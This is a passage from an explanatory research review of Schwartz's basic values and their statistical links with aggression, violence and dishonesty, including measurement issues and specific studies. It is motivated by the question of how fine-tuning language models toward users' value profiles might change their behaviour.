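# Which of Schwartz's basic values predict aggression, dishonesty, rule-breaking and risk-taking, and what this means for AI adapted to users' values

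## Schwartz's ten values and how a person's value profile is measured

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that the goals people consider important sort into ten basic values, among them power, security and benevolence. In his account, people in all cultures recognise the ten values but weight them differently. A person's value profile is the relative importance they give to each. The systematic study of values took hold in mainstream psychology only in the 1990s, according to the review *Personal Values Across Cultures* (2022). Psychologists have since compared value profiles with many kinds of behaviour, some of them harmful. The question here is which of the ten values are linked to aggression, dishonesty, rule-breaking and risk-taking, how closely, and whether the same links appear in a language model that takes on a person's values.

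Schwartz's theory is the value framework that researchers most often apply to language models, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), and some now use it to change models as well as to describe them. *Model vs. User* (2026) cites three projects that shifted models toward chosen value profiles by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models on value-survey ratings and then tested whether this also changed their results on behavioural benchmarks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models by default tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. Adapting an assistant to a user who prizes power therefore moves it away from its usual values, and a developer of personalised AI would want to know beforehand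 what else might change.

### What counts as a value

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) lists six features of values on which most theorists agree. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, so people who care about independence become agitated when something threatens it. They concern desirable goals, apply across actions and situations, and supply standards for judging what people and governments do. Each person also ranks them by importance. The sixth feature, which matters most for prediction, is that the relative importance of all the values at stake guides action, since almost any action promotes some values and works against others. Schwartz's example is churchgoing, which can express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism,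 self-direction and stimulation.

Values are broader than attitudes and norms. An attitude is a view of some specific thing, such as a speed limit. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a specific setting, such as the expectation that drivers keep to the limit. A value such as obedience can matter to someone at work, at school and in sport. Survey researchers have often blurred the difference. Schwartz's example is a popular four-question index that classed people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by their priorities for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs question produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices question produced more when inflation was high. The index therefore reflected the state of the economy as well as people's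 deeper priorities.

Traits are harder to distinguish from values because the same word often names both. A trait describes what someone is like, while a value is something they consider worth pursuing. Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that people who value creativity are not always creative, and people who conform do not always value conformity. Traits and values are therefore competing predictors of the same behavior.

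### The ten values and the circle

Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements of human life: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating social interaction, and keeping groups alive and well. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people cannot interact smoothly unless they hold back impulses that would hurt others.

| Basic value | What the person wants | Typical questionnaire items | Group |
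|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | ambitious, successful | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
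| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | freedom, creativity | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, social justice | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | helpful, honest, loyal | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble | Conservation |
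| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or violate expectations | obedient, polite | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | social order, family security | Conservation |

Several neighbouring values are easy to confuse. Achievement is about showing competence, while power is about holding a dominant position, however one gained it. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whereas tradition means deferring to customs set down in the past. Benevolence and conformity both make people cooperative, but benevolent people cooperate from an inner motive, while conforming people do so to avoid bad consequences for themselves. This difference matters when someone could misbehave unobserved.

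Some items also closely resemble the behavior they might predict. "Honest" counts toward benevolence and "daring" toward stimulation. In a widely used survey, one stimulation item describes a person who likes to take risks, and one conformity item concerns following rules even when nobody is watching. A correlation between stimulation and risk-taking therefore arises partly because both measures ask about the same thing, which is not true of a correlation between power and cheating.

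The table lists the values in their order around the value circle, and the last, security, is next to the first, power. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is next to power because seeking success for oneself goes well with seeking authority, and it is opposite benevolence because seeking success tends to get in the way of helping others. Tradition and conformity share one slice of the circle, with tradition on the outside.

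Two dimensions summarise the ten values. The first contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement), which is the pursuit of one's own interests, with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which is concern for the interests of others. The second contrasts openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), which is readiness for new experience and independent action, with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), which emphasises order and self-restriction. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience both conflicts.

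Hedonism shares features with both self-enhancement and openness to change. Like power and achievement, it is self-interested, because the pleasure is for oneself. But people who seek pleasure are usually not defending themselves against a threat, and in that respect hedonism is closer to stimulation and self-direction than to power, which Schwartz links to controlling anxiety. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, placed it nearer openness to change in about two thirds of samples. Researchers often include it in that group for convenience, which slightly affects a study's results for "openness".

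The circle is less exact than it looks in a diagram. Its broad structure has appeared in samples from 67 nations, but neighbouring values sometimes switch positions, as universalism and benevolence did in about half of the samples that used one questionnaire. The distances between values also need not be equal. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, in which the borders between colours are a matter of choice.

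### Two questionnaires, and a finer division

In the older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 short items, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) down through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). It has more steps at the top because people consider most values at least mildly important and differ in how important they find them. The score for each value is the average rating of its items.

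Children and people with little schooling can find it hard to rate abstract nouns, so Schwartz and collaborators developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for them. They simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents read short descriptions of people, which never use the word "value", and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One power item begins "It is important to him to be rich" and then mentions money and expensive things. The full version has 40 portraits. The European Social Survey, which has interviewed people across Europe every two years since 2002, adopted a version with 21.

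The two instruments agree fairly well, but they are not interchangeable. Among Israeli students who completed both, scores for the same value correlated at .67 for security, .60 for power, .50 for tradition and .44 for conformity. A person who scores high on conformity in one questionnaire may therefore score near the average in the other.

Short versions also have low internal consistency for some values. Psychologists commonly check this with Cronbach's alpha, a number up to 1 that rises as the items of a scale vary together. For the 21-item version, GESIS, a German social-science institute, reports an alpha of .72 for achievement across 29 countries but .48 for power and .40 for tradition. Alphas are low partly because the items cover the breadth of each value instead of repeating one narrow idea. The power scale, for example, has just two items, one about being rich and one about winning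 respect and having people do as one says, and many people want one but not the other.

In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle of ten values into 19 narrower ones. They split power into dominance (control over people), resources (control of material and social means) and face (maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation), which lies on the border with security. They also separated freedom of thought from freedom of action, personal from societal security, and obeying rules from not upsetting people. Benevolence became two values and universalism three, and humility, previously part of tradition, became a separate value. The researchers wrote three items for each value and tested them on 6,059 people in 10 countries, and statistical analyses could distinguish all 19 values. Neighbouring values can still be combined to recover the original ten.

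Measuring narrower values separately can change a study's conclusion. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security were much more likely to see immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not predict that view. A study that used a single broad security score would have linked both concerns to it. Similarly, if a study uses a single power score and finds that people who value power behave badly, readers cannot tell whether the wish to dominate or the wish for money explains the result.

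Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) report data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups for a later questionnaire that measures the 19 values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-item scale, used in the European Social Survey from the 2025–26 round, that measures dominance and wealth with separate questions. With 20 items for 19 values, the new scale measures nearly every value with a single question, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the old scale. Most of the evidence on harmful conduct comes from the ten-value instruments, so it usually concerns the broad version of power, which combines dominance and wealth.

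### Centring: turning ratings into priorities

Raw ratings mix two things: what a person cares about, and how freely that person hands out high marks. Suppose two people both rate power at 4.5 on a six-point scale. The first averages 4.0 over all the values and the second averages 5.2. Centring subtracts each person's own average from each score:

centred score = rating of the value − the person's average rating

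The first person's centred score for power is 4.5 − 4.0 = +0.5 and the second person's is 4.5 − 5.2 = −0.7, so the same answer marks power as a priority for the first and a low concern for the second. Schwartz considers this correction critical because action depends on trade-offs between values, which depend on their relative importance. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people or correlating one value with something else. It recommends raw scores for regressions that include several values together, because these regressions already adjust for differences in how people use the scale.

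In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) argue against routine centring because a person who rates everything highly may really be guided more by values, and centring discards that information. In European Social Survey data from 2012, people's average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life, and centring cut the correlation between self-direction and that measure from .23 to .11. Centring made little difference for specific matters such as attending religious services. Harmful acts are specific too, so centring may also make little difference when predicting them.

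Centring also has the arithmetical effect that if some values go with a behaviour, others must go against it. A person's centred scores, weighted by the number of items behind each, add up to zero, so their covariances with any behaviour, weighted the same way, do too. Borg and Bardi cite a pooled analysis of studies on agreeableness, the personality trait of being kind and cooperative. Its correlation with power was −.57 in studies that centred and −.25 in studies that did not. These were different studies, so centring may not explain the whole gap, but a reader comparing two results needs to know which kind of score each one used.

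### Reading a correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 (one falls at a constant rate as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together at a constant rate). Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, so an r of .20 means they share 4%. A correlation of that size shows up reliably in a large group but is far too weak to predict much about any one member.

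Imperfect questionnaires make r smaller than it would otherwise be. Many studies that pool earlier results therefore report ρ (rho), an estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error. The usual correction divides r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Take an r of .20 between a power scale with a reliability of .48 and a behaviour measure with a reliability of .80:

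ρ = .20 / √(.48 × .80) ≈ .32

Alpha may understate the reliability of a scale built to be broad, in which case correcting for unreliability makes the correlation too large. A corrected correlation (ρ) from one study is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one (r) from another, because the correction raises the figure without any change in the people studied.

### The wave

The order of the values around the circle implies a pattern in how a behaviour should correlate with all ten. If a behaviour serves one value especially well, people who hold neighbouring values should also be somewhat inclined to it, because those values share part of the same motive. Values further round share less of that motive, and the value on the far side conflicts with it, so people who prize that value should avoid the behaviour most. Correlations should therefore fall steadily in both directions from the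 best-served value to its opposite, forming a single wave when plotted around the full circle.

A cosine curve is the simplest shape that fits. If θ is the position of a value on the circle, φ the position of the motive that the behaviour serves best, and A the strength of the link, then

r = A × cos(θ − φ)

With ten evenly spaced values and A = .30, the correlations run .30, .24, .09, −.09, −.24 and −.30 from the peak to the opposite side. Schwartz predicts only the order of the correlations, since real values are not evenly spaced.

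Schwartz's overview of the theory illustrates it with data on three behaviours. The first is cooperation in an Israeli laboratory game, in which 90 students each chose how to divide money with an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative option meant giving up the equivalent of €0.20 so that the other person received €0.80, the most on offer. The second is voting for the centre-right over the centre-left in Italy's 2001 election. The third is the number of legal political acts, such as joining a demonstration, that French respondents reported for the past year.

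| Value | Cooperation in the game (Israel, 90 people) | Centre-right vote (Italy, about 2,850) | Political activism (France, about 1,240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −.37 | .14 | −.14 |
| Achievement | −.19 | .08 | −.07 |
| Hedonism | −.18 | .01 | .11 |
| Stimulation | −.08 | −.03 | .21 |
| Self-direction | .06 | −.08 | .17 |
| Universalism | .32 | −.28 | .28 |
| Benevolence | .38 | −.18 | .10 |
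| Tradition | .12 | .07 | −.16 |
| Conformity | .01 | .10 | −.19 |
| Security | −.08 | .20 | −.31 |

The correlation with cooperation is highest for benevolence and falls steadily in both directions around the circle of values to power. Correlations with voting follow the same pattern between security and universalism. Activism has one exception to the pattern. Its correlation with stimulation (.21) is higher than with self-direction (.17), although self-direction is closer to the peak at universalism. Schwartz attributes this to some people taking part in politics for the excitement. Exceptions like this are useful because they point to a second motive that the original hypothesis left out.

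Each column also adds up to almost exactly zero (−.01, .03 and .00) because the scores are corrected. The order of the correlations around the circle is therefore evidence for the theory, but the negative numbers on one side are not. Schwartz picked these examples as illustrations, and one of them has only 90 people, few enough that chance alone can easily move a correlation by .20 in either direction.

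The game also shows why a single value is a poor guide to behavior. Schwartz split the students into four groups by whether they were above or below the midpoint on benevolence and on power. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups. The groups were small, but benevolence seems to have done little to increase cooperation among students who also valued power highly.

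In this report, unsafe behaviour means conduct that harms or endangers people or breaks rules or trust. It has four categories. Aggression is behaviour meant to hurt someone who does not want to be hurt. Dishonesty is misleading or cheating others, usually for gain. Rule-breaking is violating laws or the formal rules of a school, workplace or other institution. Risk-taking is choosing an option with a real chance of serious loss or injury when a safer one is available. This grouping was made for this report and is not standard in psychology, where researchers study the four in separate traditions with separate measures. The categories also overlap, since a burglar breaks the law and takes a risk in the same act. But their motives differ enough that each could correlate most positively with a different value.

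## Aggression and violence: power and stimulation against universalism and conformity

Seddig and Davidov (2018), in *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior*, distinguish direct aggression, such as slapping, threatening or mocking someone, from indirect aggression, such as spreading gossip to damage someone's standing. Violence is direct aggression that aims at physical harm, so spreading a malicious rumour is aggression but not violence. Both require a human target, so punching a wall in anger is neither.

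Ohana, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents*, point out that physical and social aggression often go together in adolescence, so a general aggression score can stand for fighting, for rumour-spreading or for both. (Seth Schwartz, one of these researchers, is not the Shalom Schwartz who developed the value theory.)

People who value power have the clearest reason to use violence, since a beating or a threat can win them respect or control over people and property. Fights are also exciting and risky, which gives people who value stimulation a reason to take part. Universalism and benevolence both discourage violence because it harms other people. Conformity involves self-restraint, and most traditions also condemn violence. People who value security have reason to avoid fights, which endanger them and disturb public order.

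Seddig and Davidov expected achievement and hedonism to have no link with violence, because each value could either encourage or discourage it. Violence may help an ambitious person get ahead, but achievement means success by society's standards, and few societies approve of assault. Hedonism could encourage violence in people who enjoy it and discourage it in the many others who find it unpleasant. The researchers saw no reason to expect a link between self-direction and violence.

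Benish-Weisman, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2017) relied more on the value circle and reached a different prediction in *The relations between values and aggression*, a chapter of *Values and Behavior*, edited by Roccas and Sagiv. They expected achievement to go with aggression, though less strongly than power does, because achievement is next to power on the circle. They also expected security to restrain adolescents less than conformity does, because security borders on power and some children attack others to feel safe. The result for achievement therefore tests how well the circle predicts aggression.

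### Violence among young adults in Duisburg

Seddig and Davidov used data from a long-running study of youth crime in the German city of Duisburg, which began in 2002 with 3,910 seventh-graders. They analysed the 1,810 people who answered in both 2011 and 2013, when they were about 22 and 24. In 2011 participants rated 21 statements about their values, similar to the portraits in the European Social Survey but written in the first person. They also rated how harmful it is to hit someone in the face, to intimidate someone and to rob someone.

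At ages 22 and 24, participants reported whether in the past 12 months they had hit someone, with or without a weapon, snatched a bag or robbed someone. Anyone who reported such an act at either age counted as violent. Only 33 people did so at 22 and 25 at 24, some of them at both ages, so the results depend on nearly 50 violent people. The answers on tradition and conformity were so strongly correlated that the researchers had to merge the two values.

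| Value | Correlation with seeing violence as harmless | Correlation with violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Power | .23 | .15 (not significant) |
| Achievement | −.07 | −.01 |
| Hedonism | −.03 | .11 |
| Stimulation | .35 | .30 |
| Self-direction | −.14 | .00 |
| Universalism | −.45 | −.31 |
| Benevolence | −.27 | −.17 |
| Tradition/conformity | −.27 | −.28 |
| Security | −.27 | −.27 |

Universalism has the strongest link with violence of any value, slightly ahead of stimulation. Power's correlation with violence, .15, is weaker than one might expect and not statistically significant, as chance could fairly easily produce a correlation of that size with so few violent people. Power's link with attitudes is much clearer because it is based on all 1,810 participants, violent or not.

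These figures come from a statistical model that allows for measurement error in the value questions, so they are closer to ρ than to r. The universalism scale had a reliability of .58, and with its raw scores the correlation of −.31 would shrink to about −.24. Most of the nine values correlate positively with one another, which would not happen with centred scores, so the negative correlations are not a by-product of centring.

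Even a correlation of .31 separates violent from peaceful people poorly when violence is rare, and only about 2.7% of the sample counted as violent. If violence depends on an inclination that follows a normal distribution, the expected share is about 4% among people who score lower on universalism than five in six of the others, and about 1% among people who score correspondingly high. The risk differs by a factor of four, but about 96% of the low scorers would still report no violence.

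Men made up 51% of the original sample but only 38% of the people analysed, and Seddig and Davidov think this may have weakened the correlations. The questions also did not distinguish street fights from violence against a partner, and the two could well relate to values differently.

### Why the wave breaks

In Duisburg, the correlation with violence is highest for stimulation and lowest for universalism, although only self-direction separates these values on the value circle. Power forms a second, lower peak, and the correlations drop between the peaks, at achievement and hedonism. This pattern does not fit a single motive for violence, which would produce one wave around the circle, with the highest and lowest correlations on opposite sides.

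Seddig and Davidov conclude that people use violence for two separate reasons, dominance and thrill, and that either is enough without the other. This is a more specific claim than it sounds. Suppose that each motive produced a full cosine wave, one with its peak at power and the other with its peak at stimulation. With ten evenly spaced values, the peaks are 108° apart, and the two waves add up to

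cos(θ) + cos(θ − 108°) ≈ 1.18 × cos(θ − 54°)

That is again a single wave, and it peaks at 54°, between achievement and hedonism. If the two motives were broad, these would be the values most closely linked to violence, but their correlations with it are −.01 and .11. The motives must therefore be narrow. Whatever draws people who value power toward violence must be something that valuing achievement does not involve, and a wish to dominate fits.

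The same dip appears in attitudes to violence, which correlate .23 with power, −.07 with achievement, −.03 with hedonism and .35 with stimulation. The dip for violent behaviour might be due to chance, because few people were violent, but the correlations with attitudes draw on the whole sample. These results also contradict the prediction that achievement would go with aggression because it is next to power, at least for young adults and physical violence.

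If there are two motives, violent people don't all share one profile. Someone who wants control but dislikes excitement could be as prone to violence as someone who wants excitement but has no interest in control. Measuring only the broad groups of values would also be a mistake, because an average can hide a stronger link with one value. In Duisburg, this happens with both power and achievement, which average .07, and stimulation and self-direction, which average .15.

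Some aggression has motives that do not correspond to any of the ten values. *Bullying roles, moral disengagement, and motivational perceptions among university students* (2025) describes earlier research on young adults as focused mainly on power, social status and revenge, and adds venting frustration, seeking entertainment and imitating others as possible motives. Power and stimulation cover status and entertainment reasonably well. Revenge and frustration depend more on what has just happened to a person than on what that person values, which is one reason to expect modest correlations between values and aggression.

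### Aggression at school

Most other studies of values and aggression concern adolescents. Knafo, Daniel and Khoury-Kassabri (2008), in *Values as protective factors against violent behavior*, surveyed 907 Jewish and Arab pupils (average age 16.8) in 33 Israeli high schools. Pupils who valued power reported committing more violence, and those who valued universalism or conformity reported less. Values accounted for 12% of the variation in violence, compared with 6% for the school a pupil attended. The 12% corresponds to a correlation of about .35 for the values taken together.

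The Italian results are similar for power but agree less on the other values. *Multiple Forms and Settings of Exposure to Violence and Values* (Bacchini, Affuso and Aquilar, 2014) examined antisocial behaviour, including violence, among 369 adolescents. This behaviour was more common among those who valued power and less common among those who valued universalism or conformity, even after accounting for how much violence the adolescents had seen or suffered at home, at school and in their neighbourhood.

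*Personal Values and Moral Disengagement Promote Aggressive and Rule-Breaking Behaviours in Adolescents* (Paciello, Muratori and colleagues, 2015) compared 85 pupils from a high school in Naples with 30 patients of a clinic in Pisa who had been diagnosed with disruptive behaviour disorders. All 115 reported their own aggression on a scale that covers teasing and arguing as well as fighting. The correlation between aggression and self-enhancement was .52, much higher than any in Duisburg. The link was almost as strong (.48) in a regression that adjusted for gender and group, so the mixture of patients and pupils does not explain it. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about .37 to .64. Self-transcendence had no detectable link with aggression (−.08), which is hard to reconcile with the results from Israel and Duisburg.

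Values may predict online bullying differently from face-to-face bullying. In *Morality, values, traditional bullying, and cyberbullying in adolescence*, Menesini, Nocentini and Camodeca (2013) asked 390 Italian pupils aged 14 to 18 about their own bullying. Self-enhancement predicted cyberbullying, while pupils who scored higher on self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, reported less traditional bullying. Such concern may restrain a bully less when the victim is out of sight, though the study did not test this. The study is poor evidence on openness to change because later accounts of its results conflict. Seddig and Davidov describe the link with bullying as positive, and Benish-Weisman, Daniel and Knafo-Noam describe it as negative.

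All of these pupils reported on their own values and behaviour. People tend to hide aggression, which usually makes correlations smaller. But a habit such as trying to look good may affect a pupil's answers about both values and behaviour, which can make correlations larger. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking classmates to name the pupils who behave aggressively.

In *The interplay between values and aggression in adolescence*, Benish-Weisman (2015) asked 678 Israeli pupils six questions about aggressive classmates. In *Private Self-consciousness and Gender Moderate How Adolescents' Values Relate to Aggression*, Benish-Weisman and McDonald (2015) used classmates' nominations to measure aggression in 642 Arab and Jewish pupils with an average age just under 14. In both samples, more aggressive pupils valued self-enhancement and openness to change more, and self-transcendence and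 conservation less. According to Benish-Weisman, Daniel and Knafo-Noam, power accounted for the self-enhancement result. They also describe an unpublished thesis by Gordon (2006), in which teachers rated children aged 9 to 13. More aggressive children gave more weight to power, stimulation and hedonism, and less to universalism, security and conformity.

So power, universalism and conformity are related to aggression in the same way whether pupils, classmates or teachers report it. The way people answer questionnaires cannot explain all of that agreement, but it may still inflate the figures in studies based only on self-reports. *The revealing effect of power* (Rubel-Lifschitz, Benish-Weisman and colleagues, 2021) describes the links between values and adolescent aggression in general as low to moderate, which fits the Duisburg figures better than the .52 from Italy.

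Outside observers are not neutral either. Classmates know mainly what happens at school, and a pupil's reputation can outlast the behaviour that earned it. Ohana and colleagues warn that teachers and school records may reflect stereotypes about immigrant pupils, and that language barriers and segregation make it less practical to use classmates' nominations for these pupils. They therefore asked adolescents and their parents in 180 immigrant families in Israel about the adolescents' aggression. In their analysis of change over time, aggression was related to all four groups of values when adolescents reported it, but only to self-enhancement when parents did.

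Aggressive pupils also differ among themselves in their values. McDonald, Benish-Weisman and colleagues (2015), in *The Social Values of Aggressive–Prosocial Youth*, used classmates' nominations to sort 569 Israeli and 342 American adolescents into four groups: aggressive, helpful, both or neither. The purely aggressive pupils valued power more than each of the other groups did. Pupils who were both aggressive and helpful had values closer to those of the helpful group. The link between power values and aggression thus seems to depend heavily on pupils who are aggressive and rarely helpful.

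### When pupils act on their values

The link between values and aggression depends on the surroundings. In the Israeli high schools, power and universalism were more strongly linked to violence where violence was more common. Bacchini and colleagues similarly found that universalism went with less antisocial behaviour mainly among pupils who had witnessed a lot of violence at school.

Popularity also affects how closely values are related to aggression. Rubel-Lifschitz and colleagues asked 906 adolescents in Brazil and Israel which classmates were popular and which were openly aggressive. Values were closely related to aggression among popular pupils but unrelated to it among unpopular ones. The researchers argue that popularity gives adolescents freedom to act as they wish. Gender may have a similar effect. In the study by Benish-Weisman and McDonald, self-enhancement and openness to change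 were associated with aggression among boys but not among girls, who may face worse social consequences for being aggressive.

Benish-Weisman, Daniel and Knafo-Noam explain such differences by social norms. Where norms strongly favour or oppose aggression, most people follow them and personal values matter less. The researchers assume that a violent school has weak norms against aggression. But it could equally have a strong norm in favour of fighting, and then values should matter less there. Without a separate measure of what pupils expect of one another, the explanation can fit values mattering either more or less in violent schools.

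### Attitudes as a step between values and violence

A person can pursue power without hurting anyone. Seddig and Davidov proposed that values lead to violence through a person's attitude to violence. Someone who wants to dominate has a reason to see intimidation as acceptable, and someone who sees it as acceptable is more likely to intimidate others.

To test this, they estimated a separate model for each value and multiplied the strengths of the two steps, from value to attitude and from attitude to violence. This gives .22 × .28 ≈ .06 for power and .17 × .28 ≈ .05 for stimulation. Both results were statistically significant. The models also estimated a direct path, which is any link between value and violence that does not pass through the attitude.

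| Value | Through attitudes | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Power | .06 | .09 (not significant) |
| Stimulation | .05 | .14 (not significant) |
| Universalism | −.10 | −.15 |
| Tradition/conformity | −.07 | −.22 |
| Security | −.07 | −.26 |

Seddig and Davidov infer that the effect of power and stimulation on violence works entirely through attitudes, while the effect of the values that restrain violence works only partly through them. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Power's direct effect is larger than its indirect effect through attitudes, and stimulation's direct effect is almost as large as universalism's, which was only narrowly significant. With just under 50 violent people in the data, a non-significant effect may be real but too hard to confirm. Stimulation's direct and indirect effects also add up to only .19, well below its correlation of .30 with violence, so its link to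 violence is less certain than it first appears. The data do support the weaker conclusion that some of the effect of power and stimulation works through attitudes.

The Israeli school data suggest that different values affect violence through different attitudes. Pupils rated statements about obeying the law and statements such as "It's okay to use violence to get what you want". Their reported violence correlated at .51 with approval of violence and at −.23 with respect for the law. Benish-Weisman, Daniel and Knafo-Noam describe a follow-up analysis in which approval of violence accounted for part of the link between power and violence, and respect for the law accounted for part of the link between conformity and violence. The Duisburg models included no measure of respect for the law, which may be why tradition, conformity and security seemed to act on violence so directly there.

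Paciello and colleagues tested another possible step, moral disengagement. This is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people make their own harmful acts seem acceptable, for example by calling slaps and shoves a joke. It correlated at .37 with both self-enhancement and aggression. But adding it to the regression lowered the coefficient for self-enhancement only from .48 to .43, so such excuses explain little of why adolescents who valued power and success were more aggressive.

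Seddig and Davidov acknowledge that violence may also shape attitudes toward it, because people who hurt others may grow used to it and judge it less harmful. They measured values only once, so their data cannot show whether the attitude or the violence came first.

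## Dishonesty and cheating: power and achievement against conformity and universalism

Successful lies go unnoticed, so researchers who study dishonesty rely on self-reports even more than those who study violence. Some ask people whether they approve of a dishonest act, such as claiming credit for a colleague's work. Others ask how likely people would be to do it. A few give people a chance to cheat and count how many do. The results can differ because people don't always act on their views. A student who condemns copying, for example, may still copy when an exam goes badly.

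Feldman, Chao and colleagues used all three approaches in *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules* (2015), which reports studies with about 107,000 people. Some researchers had previously linked achievement values to more unethical conduct and others to less, and only 5 of 17 earlier studies had used Schwartz's theory. The team studied "unethicality", which is broader than dishonesty because it includes theft, bribery and keeping quiet about other people's misconduct.

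They expected self-enhancement to encourage such conduct, because it favours one's own interests even at other people's expense. They expected self-transcendence to restrain conduct that hurts others, and conservation to restrain it too, through self-discipline, respect for norms and fear of penalties. They saw nothing in openness to change that favours cheating as such, but thought people who value independence might ignore a rule they disagree with.

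### Approval of dishonesty in 12 samples

The researchers' first study pooled 12 samples with 105,928 people. In nine samples, people judged how acceptable, wrong or justifiable certain acts were. In the other three, about 1,100 people rated how likely they would be to do things such as stealing office supplies or cheating in an exam. The pooled figures therefore measure mostly approval and some intention.

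| Value | Average r | ρ | Range of ρ expected in 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | .16 | .24 | .19 to .30 |
| Achievement | .10 | .13 | .11 to .16 |
| Hedonism | .13 | .18 | .09 to .28 |
| Stimulation | .16 | .21 | .16 to .26 |
| Self-direction | .03 | .04 | −.01 to .10 |
| Universalism | −.14 | −.20 | −.25 to −.15 |
| Benevolence | −.11 | −.15 | −.18 to −.12 |
| Tradition | −.12 | −.20 | −.29 to −.10 |
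| Conformity | −.15 | −.22 | −.30 to −.14 |
| Security | −.10 | −.14 | −.18 to −.10 |

Among the four groups of values, ρ was .31 for self-enhancement, .20 for openness to change, −.25 for self-transcendence and −.26 for conservation. Self-direction is the only value whose range includes zero, so its link with approval does not generalise. The value scores were centred, so some negative correlations were inevitable.

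Achievement correlates less with dishonesty than the values next to it do, as it did with violence in Duisburg. The ranges for power and achievement do not overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is smaller than in Duisburg, and achievement's correlation stays positive. This makes sense, because a false claim can bring an ambitious person success in a way that an assault rarely does. Still, power accounts for most of the link between self-enhancement and dishonesty.

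The evidence is less varied than twelve samples would suggest, because two large surveys, the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey, supply 103,058 of the participants (97%), and the pooling method gives larger samples more weight. The European survey asked how wrong it is to make false insurance claims, buy stolen goods or commit traffic offences. The World Values Survey asked whether it is justifiable to claim benefits one is not entitled to, dodge a fare, cheat on taxes or take a bribe. Several of these acts are crimes, and a traffic offence need not involve deception. The ten small samples, mostly students in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, are a useful check because their participants answered longer questionnaires about business or everyday dishonesty.

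Feldman and colleagues tested whether culture changes the links and found no sign that it does. However, sampling error and unreliable measures account for only about 5% to 6% of the variation between samples in the correlations for tradition and conformity. The rest could come from culture, but it could equally come from the choice of questions. The pooled analysis also treats each of the two surveys as a single sample, although they cover 32 and 40 countries, so it averages out differences between the countries in each survey.

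### How well the wave fits

To check whether the ten correlations follow the value circle, the researchers used a shape-consistency score devised by Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer. It compares the observed correlations with a template of ten numbers, which are the predicted heights of the wave at each value. A score near 1 means that the correlations and the template rise and fall together, and a score near −1 means that one rises where the other falls. Boer and Fischer count 0.4 as weak, 0.6 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

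A template that contrasts self-transcendence with self-enhancement scored −0.62, which is negative because the template puts self-transcendence at the top. Feldman and colleagues then built a template from their own hypothesis, giving power and achievement 0.95, hedonism 0.59, stimulation and self-direction 0, tradition and security −0.59, and universalism, benevolence and conformity −0.95. This template scored 0.88, and 0.96 in the small samples alone.

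The score of 0.88 is only limited support for this hypothesis. The template puts stimulation at zero, but stimulation had the second-highest correlation. A cosine wave fitted to the same ten correlations, with the values evenly spaced, matches them about as well (0.91) and peaks close to hedonism. The data therefore support a single broad wave, but not this hypothesis in particular. Shape consistency also ignores size, so correlations a tenth as large would have given the same score.

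One of the published scores looks wrong. The researchers report −0.14 for a template contrasting conservation with openness to change, and conclude that this contrast plays no part. Simply correlating their published figures with each template gives values close to their other two scores, but about −0.43 for this one. That would count as weak consistency, and it fits better with the clear links they found for both groups of values.

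### A lie for two cents

The second study measured actual lying. The researchers paid 135 Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 10 US cents to answer a survey that included questions about their values. They then told the workers that European Union rules required a 2-cent bonus for EU residents and that nobody could check a worker's location, and asked whether they lived in the EU. The researchers used software to confirm that none of them did.

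About 18 of the workers (13%) lied. Lying correlated at .20 with self-enhancement and −.20 with conservation. A worker one standard deviation above average on self-enhancement had about 1.8 times the average worker's odds of lying. With so few liars, the true correlation with self-enhancement could plausibly be anywhere from .03 to .36.

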